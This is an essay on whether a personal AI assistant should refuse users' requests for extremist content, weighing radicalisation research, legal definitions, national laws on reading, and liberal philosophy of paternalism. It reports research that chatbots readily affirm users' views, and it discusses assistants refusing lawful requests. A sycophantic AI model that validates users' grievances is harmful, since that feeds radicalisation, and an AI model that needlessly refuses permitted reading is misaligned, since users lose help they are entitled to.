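# Should a Personal AI Assistant Ever Refuse to Help Its User Pursue Extremist Content?

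## The question and the terms it turns on

A personal AI assistant is a system that answers questions and carries out tasks for one user, often with a memory of past conversations and access to the web. Some users ask their assistants for extremist content, meaning material that promotes or justifies violence or the denial of rights for an ideological cause, though people dispute the limits of that category. They may want the assistant to find, summarise, collect or write such material, for reasons that range from coursework to support for the cause. When the assistant should help, steer the user elsewhere or decline is a question in the ethics of AI, but the answer also depends on free-speech law and research on how people come to hold extremist views.

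Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should refuse to help plan an attack. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism reports one such alleged case in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026). Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that the suspect used AI in the planning. The dispute is over whether an assistant should help users read, follow or collect extremist content.

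### What a personal assistant does

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an assistant by its function, as an artificial agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf. Those actions should match what the user expects, and the assistant should check in before doing anything unexpected. It has some freedom to choose how to pursue goals, but only the user sets them. An assistant is personal when it mainly helps one individual, rather than a family, a small firm or customers in general.

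The definition of an assistant deliberately excludes moral criteria, so it can't settle whether an assistant should fetch a manifesto, even though it seems to make refusal a malfunction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leaves "promotes the user's well-being" out of the definition because people can reasonably disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue. It adds that the interests of society and of developers count alongside the user's expectations.

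Consumer products now do most of what the definition describes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells always-on agents called "dots". Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user closes the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out*). Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Meta and Anthropic launched rival products in September and October 2026, and OpenAI's reached subscribers on its $20-a-month plan worldwide on 2 December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). ChatGPT remembers details of its users and what they look up (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*).

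The advertised uses are mundane. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that watches several websites for apartments within the user's budget, or starts a refund request once the user approves. Schwartz (2026), in *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning*, describes a scheduled daily briefing. The same tools could monitor a political movement's channels instead of apartment listings.

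A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the user picks one, reads it and judges it. A social media feed chooses items that the user never asked for, but it also includes other people, some of whom will object to what they see. An assistant responds to a request, as a search engine does, but it does the reading for the user and answers in its own words, and the exchange is private.

Extremism researchers worry most about the privacy of conversations with an assistant. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describe sustained one-to-one exchanges in which a grievance can grow without being checked by peers and community norms. They add that chatbots tend to agree with people, and cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to affirm what a user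 said than to criticise it. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which brings governments and technology companies together against violent extremism, also sees fewer checks and balances in private AI conversations than on other platforms. People do bring their grievances to chatbots. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, observes that millions now use them as confidants. According to *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, a survey of how AI systems answer questions about subjects such as jihad, an assistant may be the first place people, especially the young, take a question they would once have asked a teacher or a religious authority.

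An assistant could matter here as a voice, through what it tells the user, or as a conduit, through what it fetches. Dukić and colleagues studied the voice role by putting hateful and conspiratorial ideas to chatbots and coding the replies. They start from the premise, taken from earlier ISD work, that one-to-one interaction has more to do with radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content does, and they acknowledge that little data links either to real-world action. A request for extremist content mainly involves the conduit role, because the assistant finds, condenses or stores material that somebody else wrote, such as a manifesto. Findings about one role don't automatically apply to the other, although summarising involves some of both.

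### Radicalisation and counter-radicalisation

Radicalisation is, at its simplest, the process by which people become extremists. Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, points out that nobody who studies the subject thinks this happens overnight or from a single cause. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* uses a model from Gunaratna, Bélanger and Kruglanski that has three ingredients: needs, such as a wish for purpose; narratives that explain a grievance and assign blame; and networks of other people. If the model is right, a manifesto supplies only the narrative, while a movement's channels may also supply some of the network.

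Definitions of radicalisation differ on where the process ends. For some writers, it ends in belief (cognitive radicalisation), and for others it ends in violent or coercive action (behavioural radicalisation). Official definitions show the same split. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police described people moving from mainstream beliefs to extremist views, without mentioning violence. The British government described people coming to support terrorism and then, in some cases, joining terrorist groups.

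Scholars disagree about how far belief explains violence. John Horgan and Randy Borum hold that extremist belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for terrorism, and that researchers should therefore study how people get involved and worry less about what they think. Neumann replies that the behaviour often makes no sense without the ideas. Irish Republican recruits blew up police stations while Tibetan separatists resisted peacefully, partly because of what each movement taught its members about violence. People can also be moved by a doctrine without understanding it in depth. None of the four men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 was an ideologue, yet one of them had listened to a preacher's recordings every day long before he met the ringleader. The order of events suggests that the recordings influenced him but doesn't prove it, because a man already drawn to violence might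 also seek out such recordings.

Both camps accept that extremists vastly outnumber terrorists. Hilary Pilkington notes that even those whose definitions centre on violence acknowledge that only a small proportion of people with radical ideas go on to commit it. Most people who radicalise in the cognitive sense never hurt anybody.

Counter-radicalisation covers efforts to prevent, interrupt or reverse radicalisation, so the ambiguity about end-points applies to it too. Neumann describes two traditions as ideal types, not as accounts of particular countries. In the "Anglo-Saxon" tradition, the state intervenes through the police when a person intends to break the law, but not over opinions, however ugly. The "European" tradition treats extremist ideas as dangerous in themselves. It was shaped by the memory of the 1930s, when the Nazi party reached power through elections after its share of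 the German vote rose from 2.8 per cent in 1928 to 33.1 per cent four years later. On this view, a democracy has to defend itself well before anyone commits a crime, through civic education and open political challenge as well as policing.

The first tradition can ignore bullying and intimidation that stop just short of a crime, while the second lets governments expand what counts as extremism to include their opponents. The evidence does not show which tradition works better because, as Neumann says, the programmes on both sides lack control groups and a reliable way to isolate their effects. Griffith University's *When does someone radicalise and deradicalise?* (2020) adds that evaluators struggle to measure success when nobody has agreed what a programme is meant to prevent.

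Although a developer is not a government, any rule it writes for an assistant will lean towards one tradition or the other. An assistant on the Anglo-Saxon model would summarise a lawful movement's posts without comment and stop only when the user meant to break the law. An assistant on the European model would already treat the user's drift towards the movement as a reason to act.

### What the assistant could do

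"Something" covers a lot of ground. Here are the options, in rough order of how much they intrude on the user:

1. Help. The assistant does the task as it would any other.
2. Help with context. It does the task and adds information, such as what the author of a manifesto went on to do, or which of the claims are false.
3. Nudge. It changes how it presents the options, perhaps by listing a historian's analysis above the original text, and leaves every option open.
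4. Redirect. It offers other material, or a human service such as a counsellor or a programme for people leaving extremist movements.
5. Help in part. It does some of the task and declines the rest, for instance by summarising a manifesto without supplying the full text.
6. Refuse. It declines the whole request.
7. End the conversation, or close the user's account.
8. Alert others, who might be a reviewer at the company, a relative or the police.

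The order is debatable in places. A history student, for example, may find the offer of a counsellor more insulting than a missing download link. An assistant can also combine options, for instance by refusing and offering a referral. Some partial refusals look like help, such as a daily digest that drops certain posts when the user has no way of noticing.

How an assistant handles a request is separate from the stance it takes on the user's beliefs. Dukić and colleagues classify stance on a range from active encouragement, through uncritical validation and rebuttal, to refutation with guidance or sources of support. An assistant can summarise a manifesto and rebut it in the same reply. It can also decline to fetch the text while assuring the user that the grievance behind the request is justified, which might well be worse. Dukić and colleagues also urge companies to develop more options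 between refusal and account closure, including referrals for users who pose no imminent danger, and to set clear procedures for reporting the most serious cases.

### Five test requests

Arguments about "extremist content" in general tend to slide between very different situations. Five requests help to keep them apart.

- The student wants a summary of an attacker's manifesto for coursework.
- The subscriber, an adult who sympathises with a lawful movement, wants a daily digest of its channels.
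- The collector wants the assistant to find and save the full text of a manifesto, or footage of an attack.
- The propagandist wants a recruitment leaflet.
- The aggrieved user has moved over several weeks from a personal grievance to admiring people who carried out attacks, and now asks for more of their writing.

The student and the collector may want the same document. They differ in how much of it they want, in what form, and for what purpose, and the assistant usually has to take their word about the purpose. A collector might be an archivist, a journalist or a fan.

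The subscriber is requesting an ordinary product feature for legal content. The request is also a standing instruction, so by agreeing once, the assistant commits to delivering the content every morning, including when the channels turn nastier.

The propagandist is asking the assistant to make new extremist content, and the people at risk are the leaflet's readers. The other four users are asking for things to read or watch themselves.

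The aggrieved user is the hardest of the five. Without the history, the latest message could have come from the student, and an assistant without memory could not see that history. Dukić and colleagues describe "active verification", in which people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and this user is probably doing that. They distinguish it from consulting a chatbot at the point of intent, when someone wants reassurance or justification for violence. As far as the assistant could tell, none of the five has reached that point.

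### The argument for refusal

The case for refusing such requests rests on five premises.

| Premise | Claim | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The content moves some users towards violence. | Whether extremist content radicalises those who seek it |
| Effectiveness | Refusing reduces this. | Whether withholding content works |
| Detection | The assistant can tell harmful pursuit from legitimate pursuit. | Telling who is at risk, and when to alert others |
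| Proportion | The harm prevented outweighs the cost to users. | What a refusal takes from the user, for the cost; the conclusion, for the balance |
| Legitimacy | Someone is entitled to draw the line. | What counts as extremist content, and who decides |

The argument works only if all five premises hold for the particular request. They could hold for the propagandist and fail for the student, so each request has to be judged separately. Even when a premise fails, the assistant shouldn't always simply help. If refusal is ineffective, redirecting the user or arguing with them might still do some good, and each of those has its own evidence.

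The influence premise is about violence, in keeping with the Anglo-Saxon tradition. A reader who leans towards the European tradition could substitute the weaker claim that the content moves some users towards extremist belief, and count that as enough harm. This claim is easier to establish, but it makes the legitimacy premise much harder to defend, because whoever draws the line is then deciding which beliefs an adult's own assistant should help to prevent.

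## What counts as extremist content, and who decides

The legitimacy premise requires a definition of extremist content that careful people could apply to the same manifesto and mostly reach the same answer. It also requires someone with the standing to impose that definition on an adult's own assistant. Governments have sought such a definition for years without much success. RUSI's *Redefining Extremism*, an analysis from a British security think tank, describes definitions of extremism as "inevitably subjective" because each country's history shapes them. A British Extremism Bill collapsed in 2015 when the government couldn't find a legally acceptable definition.

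### Lists, features and illegality

Under the simplest rule, the assistant would refuse anything published by an organisation on an official list. In Britain, the Home Secretary may ban ("proscribe") an organisation if they believe it commits, prepares, promotes or encourages terrorism. Lists have the advantage that anyone can read them, software can check a name against them instantly, and a politician is accountable for each entry.

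A list of banned organisations is a poor guide to which texts are extremist, though. It covers a banned group's ceasefire offer, which a journalist might need, but misses the manifesto of an attacker who belonged to no group. It also reflects the priorities of whoever compiled it. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), a study of extremist text in AI training data, observes that the lists technology platforms use focus largely on jihadism. It suggests that this may be why nine of the 30 texts read closely for the study contained far-right narratives and none contained jihadist ones.

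The alternative is to look at the content itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) obliges hosting services to take down terrorist content within an hour of an official order. Material counts as terrorist content if it does one of these things:

- incites terrorist offences, directly or indirectly, in a way that creates a danger that someone will commit one
- solicits people to commit such offences or contribute to them
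- solicits people to take part in a terrorist group's activities
- gives instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of terrorism
- threatens a terrorist offence.

Glorifying past attacks can amount to indirect incitement. Authorship by a group on the EU's own list is an important factor in the assessment, but not a decisive one.

Even this careful definition can't be applied by reading the text alone. It exempts polemical views in public debate and material disseminated for education, journalism, art, research or counter-terrorism, and it requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of the dissemination. So the same manifesto can be terrorist content on a fan channel and a legitimate document in a university archive. For an assistant, the difficulty is therefore in judging the user's purpose rather than the text.

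The EU definition also leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by extremism. It doesn't list dehumanisation as a feature, so posts comparing a minority to vermin fall outside it unless they also advocate or threaten terrorism. A developer could add dehumanisation to its own list, but it would then have to find a way to exempt histories of genocide that quote such language, and decide how to treat a fair amount of everyday political abuse.

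The regulation also doesn't oblige an assistant to do anything in the typical case. It applies only to material made available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) confirms that privately shared content is exempt. A reply to one user is almost certainly private in this sense. Developers can adopt the EU's definition, but they can't claim that the regulation requires them to use it here.

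The UK Government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024) is much wider because it is based on ideology and aims rather than terrorist offences. It defines extremism as "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims: to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create a permissive environment for either. The guidance protects the right to hold any belief and to campaign lawfully. It defines "intolerance" as active repression, which goes beyond strong dislike. Under the guidance, assessors should first consider intention and, if that is unclear, look for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances in six months.

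This definition could cover the vermin posts. It also comes close to covering the assistant, since its examples of creating a permissive environment include giving extremists an "uncritical platform" and disseminating their propaganda. A plain daily digest of the subscriber's channels resembles that. But the definition requires intention, and the government wrote it to help departments decide whom to fund, meet or legitimise. It classifies people and groups by their conduct over months, so it is not much use for classifying individual documents.

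Humanists UK's *Extremists ‘negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others’* (2024) welcomed some aspects of the government's 2024 definition of extremism but criticised parts of it as broad, vague and potentially arbitrary. Until then the government had used "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", which the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg, giving evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described as more a glossary summary than a definition. The present government has kept its predecessor's 2024 wording, and its 2026 policy paper *Protecting What Matters* promises to embed it across departments. Officials have disagreed about what to look for. According to Middle East Eye's *Home Office ministers reject their own department's review of counter-extremism policy*, ministers disowned a leaked internal review that proposed targeting behaviour instead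 of ideology.

The remaining standard is illegality. A developer that refuses only what the law forbids can rely on the legislature's authority and needs no theory of extremism. But the law forbids very little of this material in some countries and a great deal in others. The British government acknowledges that most extremist material is legal and that some Islamist and neo-Nazi groups operate lawfully. Laws also tend to regulate what people do with a text, so the same file may be lawful to read but unlawful to share.

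Four hard cases show how differently the approaches behave.

| Material | List of banned organisations | Features, as in the EU regulation | Illegality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone attacker's manifesto | Misses it | Depends on who shares it and why | Lawful to read in the US; New Zealand made possession of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto a crime |
| A banned group's ceasefire offer | Catches it | Lets it through | Generally lawful to read in democracies |
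| A lawful movement's posts comparing a minority to vermin | Misses them | Misses them unless they advocate or threaten terrorism | Lawful to publish in the US, potentially a crime in Germany |
| A Jehovah's Witness tract on Russia's list of extremist materials | Catches it in Russia | Lets it through | Unlawful to distribute in Russia |

### How far the definitions agree in practice

Even if philosophers can always find hard cases, the definitions might mostly pick out the same texts. Nikolaev and Mattheis partially tested this by having several models search a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, using three definitions. The first was the British definition. The second, from the researcher J.M. Berger, defines extremism as the belief that an in-group's success can't be separated from hostile action against an out-group.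 The third, from the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid, is a list of traits such as intolerance and a preference for violence over persuasion.

Google's Gemma 4 classified 301 documents as extremist under Berger's definition, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the British one. The British and Schmid results overlapped fairly well, with 154 documents in common. The British and Berger results had 153 in common, so about half of the documents that met Berger's definition did not meet the British one.

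Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 texts that both Gemma 4 and a second model had classified as extremist, ten for each definition. She judged only 10 of them to be extremist: five found with the British definition, three with Schmid's and two with Berger's. Six others were hate speech without extremist narratives, and four were news reports. One of the texts found with the British definition argued against extremism.

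Thirty texts is a small sample, and these were mid-size models chosen to run on one or two graphics cards. A frontier model would presumably misclassify fewer news reports as propaganda. Better models wouldn't remove the disagreement between Berger's definition and the others, though, because it comes from the definitions themselves.

*Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* examined what assistants already say about contested ideologies. It put 25 neutrally worded questions to 13 general-purpose AI systems, five specialised Islamic ones and a Character.AI persona modelled on Sayyid Qutb, the Egyptian writer whose work still shapes jihadist thought. Twelve questions concerned Islamism, the political ideology of organising law and government on Islamic principles, and thirteen concerned jihadism, which uses a militant reading of jihad to justify violence.

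Every system, including the Qutb persona, rejected jihadism, but their answers on Islamism differed. The general-purpose systems treated it as a legitimate subject of debate, raised concerns about authoritarianism and conditionally tolerated its non-violent forms. One of the Islamic systems, Usul, rejected secularism and affirmed an Islamic state as a religious obligation, but denied that violence was necessary to achieve it. Two others held that Islam matters to public life but prescribes no particular political system, and the remaining two declined to take sides.

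Usul's answer is a good test of the definitions. The EU regulation would not cover any of it. Under the British definition, careful officials could in good faith conclude either that it promotes an ideology incompatible with parliamentary democracy or that it is simply a religious opinion that recommends no unlawful means.

The researchers asked questions only in English and never followed up. They also based their definitions of Islamism and jihadism on answers from the AI systems they were surveying, so some agreement is unsurprising. Despite these limits, the pattern fits the rest of the evidence, with broad agreement about endorsing violence and very little about ideologies that reject the present order peacefully.

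### The law on reading

Most law on extremist content concerns people who publish or distribute it. A user who asks an assistant for a manifesto mainly wants to read it, and countries differ sharply on whether reading can be a crime.

Britain punishes access to material that is practically useful to terrorists. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. An amendment that took effect in April 2019 extended this to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. A single viewing is enough, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a terrorist purpose.

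A reasonable excuse is a defence. The Act gives three examples: the person had no reason to believe that the document contained such information, or was working as a journalist, or was doing academic research. Other excuses can succeed too. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

In *K v Regina* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that section 58 covers only documents likely to provide practical assistance, not those that simply encourage terrorism. A manifesto made up entirely of grievance and racial theory is therefore safe to read under this section, but one with a chapter on choosing weapons may not be. The student who gets a summary without that chapter runs little risk, while the collector who asks for the full text could be committing an offence without realising it.

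People end up in court over the material they collect. A summary of *R v G, R v J* by the barristers' chambers 5KBW describes a defendant with several hundred hours of recordings and several thousand pages of documents, ranging from religious and political works to extreme Islamist material. He pleaded guilty to four section 58 counts, then withdrew those pleas after the 2008 ruling. In *R v Daniel Creagh*, Hill (2018), then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, discusses a man whom a jury acquitted over an online "Anarchist Cookbook". *(Un)reasonable excuses* (Dinesson, 2022) argues that section 58 needs reform, particularly because of how it treats autistic defendants.

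Parliament wrote section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 for people who open documents themselves. Its wording doesn't settle whether a user has "accessed" a bomb manual when an assistant reads it in its own cloud browser and returns two harmless paragraphs. The supplier is more exposed than the reader, because the Terrorism Act 2006 separately covers anyone who provides a service that enables others to obtain or read a terrorist publication, if the provider intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about doing so. A British developer could therefore have a legal reason to refuse to supply propaganda that its user may lawfully read.

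In 2017, France's Constitutional Council twice stopped the country from punishing people for reading propaganda. A 2016 law had set a penalty of up to two years in prison for habitually visiting websites that incited or glorified terrorism and showed killings. In February 2017 the Council struck the offence down as a breach of the freedom of communication, which includes access to online services. It found the offence unnecessary, because the authorities could already prosecute terrorist preparation, monitor suspects and block websites. It also found the offence disproportionate, because the law punished repeated reading without requiring any intention to commit terrorism. The exemption for reading in "good faith" was so unclear that people couldn't tell what was lawful.

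Parliament brought the offence back within weeks. The new version applied only to readers who lacked a legitimate reason and also showed adherence to the ideology on the site. In December the Council struck that version down too, reasoning that habitually reading such a site and agreeing with it doesn't establish a will to commit terrorist acts.

The aggrieved user, who reads attackers' work and admires them, closely resembles the person the revised French law described. The Council's reasoning is a strong argument against treating such a user as a terrorist but a weaker one against refusing the request, because a state needs far better grounds to imprison someone than a company needs to decline to fetch a document.

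Russia, by contrast, has since September 2025 fined people 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (roughly $40 to $60) for deliberately searching for and accessing material they know to be extremist, including through a virtual private network. The offence depends heavily on a federal list of extremist materials with more than 5,000 entries, and nobody has to show that an entry would help a terrorist or that the reader meant any harm.

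American law protects the reader most strongly. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that required the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The statute didn't forbid anyone to read the material, but the Court reasoned that having to ask an official for it would deter people, especially those in sensitive jobs such as teaching. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state couldn't criminalise possessing obscene films at home, though it could restrict their distribution.

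Both rulings constrain the government, so an American developer remains free to refuse. *Lamont* is still relevant to the design of an assistant, because a system that provides a manifesto only after the user explains why they want it works much like the reply card in that case. The user may reasonably wonder who will see the explanation.

### Lists that shift, and lists that serve governments

In Russia, the government controls the extremist label and the courts don't resist. The Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremist in 2017. A Moscow court banned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation in 2021, and in 2023 the Supreme Court banned an "international LGBT movement" that had no members, offices or leaders to defend it. The Taliban had been on Russia's terrorist list since 2003, but Russia suspended their ban in April 2025 as it drew closer to their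 government in Kabul. An assistant that treated the Russian lists as authoritative would refuse to summarise the foundation's investigations into official corruption, yet would become more willing to relay Taliban statements.

Palestine Action is a harder case, because Britain has independent courts and each side has a serious argument. The group took direct action, mostly against defence firms, and in June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base and damaged two planes. The government banned the group the following month. British law can treat serious property damage for a political cause as terrorism, even when nobody intends to hurt anyone.

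In February 2026 the High Court found the ban unlawful, partly because it interfered disproportionately with free speech and assembly, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges found that the group had carried out three terrorist incidents, operated through covert cells, and sought to close a lawful business "by intimidation, not persuasion". They gave the Home Secretary considerable latitude on national security. They also accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who feared their views might look like support for the group.

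The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori) v Secretary of State* (2026) records a further hearing on 4 and 5 November, limited to whether the ban on Palestine Action is compatible with the rights to expression and assembly. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), the barrister for Huda Ammori, the group's co-founder, argued that only three of its 385 actions over five years met the definition of terrorism. Two Jewish organisations replied that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, and that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. Another Jewish group called that a misrepresentation. The justices reserved judgment and had not published it by early December 2026, so the ban remains in force.

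Under the ban on Palestine Action, police made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Tobin (2026) in *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*. That is over a third of all British terrorism arrests since the attacks of September 2001. *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (2026), from the journalists' association AEJ UK, reports that more than 700 people face charges that carry up to six months in prison. Tobin adds that the Irish novelist Sally Rooney's books can no longer be sold in Britain because she plans to give royalties to the group.

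The British ban differs in kind from Russia's because it went through Parliament and the government has had to defend it in three courts, one of which ruled against it. But even an honest list of banned groups can be a bad way to filter what people read. A rule that blocked anything connected with a banned group would block the group's own account of the case, which anyone following the litigation might want, and perhaps a novel about young people in Dublin. A developer that adjusted its rule to each judgment would have had to reconsider it in February and June, and may have to again when the Supreme Court rules.

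### Whose line a global assistant should follow

A company with users in a hundred countries could follow each user's local law, apply its own standard everywhere, or let each user decide.

The best argument for letting local law decide is accountability. Legislators face elections, and courts can overturn a bad rule, as the French Constitutional Council did twice, while a company's policy team is subject to neither check. Users also have their own interest in knowing the law. A British collector would surely want to know that possessing the full text of a document could lead to prison, and a Russian user would want to know that the search itself is an offence.

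As the Russian examples show, where courts and elections don't restrain the government, an assistant that follows local law serves whoever is in power. A company may have to obey such a law or leave the market, but it can still tell users that the law is the reason for a refusal. It shouldn't present a banned religious tract as dangerous.

A single company standard protects users from that kind of government, at least where the company can resist. It also treats people who make the same request alike. If the company publishes the standard, as some developers do, outsiders can criticise it. The convergence on jihadism in *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* suggests a common standard on endorsing violence is possible. Companies are also entitled to some standards of their own, just as a bookshop may decline to stock a manifesto without claiming any right to stop people reading it.

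The bookshop comparison weakens as assistants become fewer, larger and harder to leave. A customer can go to another shop, but someone whose assistant holds years of memories and runs their daily affairs can't switch so easily. If the few leading developers all adopted the British definition of extremism, it would apply far beyond Britain, which the British government never sought, and users elsewhere would have no vote on it and no court to appeal to.

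One argument for letting users choose is that if careful people can't agree on whether a peaceful but illiberal movement is extremist, an adult has at least as good a claim as a distant company to decide what to read. Users could also set finer preferences than allowing or blocking everything, such as asking for critical context alongside political channels or excluding graphic footage. Someone who knows that they spiral when angry could tell the assistant, while calm, to push back when that happens.

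Letting users choose their own settings doesn't protect the people at risk from a propagandist's recruitment leaflet or from instructions for violence, because those people haven't chosen anything. It also works poorly for children, and for users whose judgement has deteriorated so far that they would never pick the protective setting.

Each of the three answers can apply to different material. A company standard is easiest to justify for a small core on which the definitions largely agree, namely incitement to violence, recruitment for violent groups and practical instructions. Local law can add restrictions, which the assistant should attribute to the law rather than present as its own judgement. For the large remainder, including lawful movements with ugly ideas, nobody has shown a better claim to decide than the adult who wants to read it. Divided this way, the legitimacy premise holds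 for refusing the propagandist whose leaflet recruits for violence and for withholding the weapons chapter from the collector. It doesn't hold for refusing the student's summary or the subscriber's digest, even if the developer is confident that the movement is bad.

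## What a refusal takes from the user

A developer can have good standing to draw a line and still draw it at too high a cost to users. For the proportion premise to hold, the harm that a refusal prevents has to outweigh that cost, so the premise needs some account of what the user loses. Most people would answer "autonomy", but the word covers at least three things:

- freedom from interference, meaning that nobody stops the user from reading what they have chosen to read
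- the capacity to form their own beliefs, which depends partly on access to what other people think, including people who are badly wrong
- a claim on help, meaning that somebody else has a duty to assist them.

If an assistant declines to summarise an attacker's manifesto that is easy to find online, a student can still read it, but may understand the attacker a little less well by the deadline. People mostly disagree about whether the student had any claim on the assistant's help. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon once based a theory of free expression on autonomy and came to regret it. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he asks colleagues to "please stop talking about autonomy", because giving conflicting interests the same name makes the conflict harder to understand.

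### Protecting the user and protecting other people

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) holds that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is a reason to advise or warn them, but not to compel them. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may grab them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide.

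Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between hard and soft paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults from the results of their own voluntary choices. Soft paternalism intervenes only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, for instance because the person is under duress, has a fact wrong, or is too upset to think. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that the more serious and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism, at least as a basis for criminal law.

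The subscriber is a competent adult who knows what the movement's channels contain, so refusing the digest for the subscriber's own good would be an especially intrusive form of hard paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes welfare paternalism, which protects things like health, from moral paternalism, which protects a person's character. An assistant that withholds a lawful movement's posts to keep its user from becoming a worse person is practising moral paternalism.

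Arneson thinks Feinberg's position is too absolute. Some paternalistic rules, such as seat-belt laws, barely reduce a person's control over their life, while a theocracy that dictates how to live takes nearly all of it. Arneson sees no principled reason to hold back when the intrusion is slight and the good at stake is enormous. Refusing to deliver one manifesto seems closer to a seat-belt law. But a standing refusal to relay a lawful movement's posts, unlike a seat-belt law, depends on disapproval of the user's opinions, so it shares some of what makes the theocracy objectionable even though the intrusion is small.

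Most people who favour refusal are worried mainly about the people the user might attack, and a rule that protects strangers isn't paternalistic. Mill agrees that anyone may step in when they see a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime". Short of that, he is wary of prevention. He points out that almost any lawful freedom makes some crime easier. A government with a free hand to prevent crime could therefore restrict nearly anything, including reading about politics.

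Mill's treatment of poisons, which can be used for murder but also have useful purposes, is a decent guide to handling requests for a manifesto. He would let the law require a warning label, because no buyer could want to be ignorant of what they had bought. He would also let it require sellers to keep a register of buyers' names and stated purposes. He would not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, since that would make honest purchases expensive or impossible. An assistant that helps and adds context is doing the equivalent of labeling the poison. The register transfers less well, because asking for a manifesto may reveal much more about a person's politics than buying arsenic does. The reply card in *Lamont* raised a similar worry.

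Mill allows restrictions aimed at one person. For example, someone convicted of violence while drunk could face a special penalty for getting drunk again. The aggrieved user's history is weaker grounds for similar treatment, because it consists of grievances and admiration, whereas Mill's drinker had already hurt somebody.

### Harm that passes through the reader's own judgement

Mill's principle leaves a gap. If a manifesto persuades a reader to attack someone, the victim is a third party, so the harm principle seems to allow restriction. In 1972 Scanlon offered an argument that closes most of the gap, which Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, sets out and partly revives. It runs roughly as follows:

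1. A state has only those powers that citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as autonomous.
2. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on.
3. They know they will sometimes get this wrong, but they wouldn't let a government choose which arguments reach them on that ground.
4. So a state may not restrict expression because it would give people false beliefs, or because it would persuade them that some harmful act was worth doing. It may punish the act.

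The argument protects persuasion but not technical help. Scanlon's example was a recipe for making nerve gas at home, which he thought a state could ban. The argument would protect the racial theory in a manifesto but not the chapter on weapons. The Court of Appeal drew nearly the same line in *K v Regina*, for quite different reasons.

If Scanlon was right in 1972, a government couldn't use the influence premise to justify restricting propaganda, even if the premise were true, because the argument covers content that moves people towards violence by convincing them. But Scanlon soon noticed that the argument would also rule out laws against deceptive advertising, and by 2011 was calling the general appeal to autonomy "implausibly broad". In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon still prefers autonomy theories to their main rival, which bases free speech on democracy, but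 judges the 1972 version mistaken in important respects.

Scanlon's revised view is more modest and probably sturdier. He still holds that governments may not restrict political speech for fear that citizens will form false beliefs, but now because that power would threaten people's strong interest in making up their own minds about politics. He also weighs the interests of speakers who want an audience and of third parties who want to live in a society with healthy politics. Third parties also have an interest in staying alive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* records the objection that even listeners who value their autonomy don't want to be murdered by someone a speaker has incited.

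Godfrey-Smith thinks the core of the old argument survives without its Kantian foundations, and applies it to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws. On this view, making up one's own mind deserves special protection because everyone, including the authorities, is still trying to find the truth and will make mistakes. Godfrey-Smith concedes that, without those foundations, a critic can ask why this interest shouldn't be weighed against others like any other, and it is hard to see a decisive reply. An assistant therefore has a poor reason to withhold political material from an adult if it does so because the material might persuade them, though an extreme enough danger could outweigh the adult's interest in deciding for themselves.

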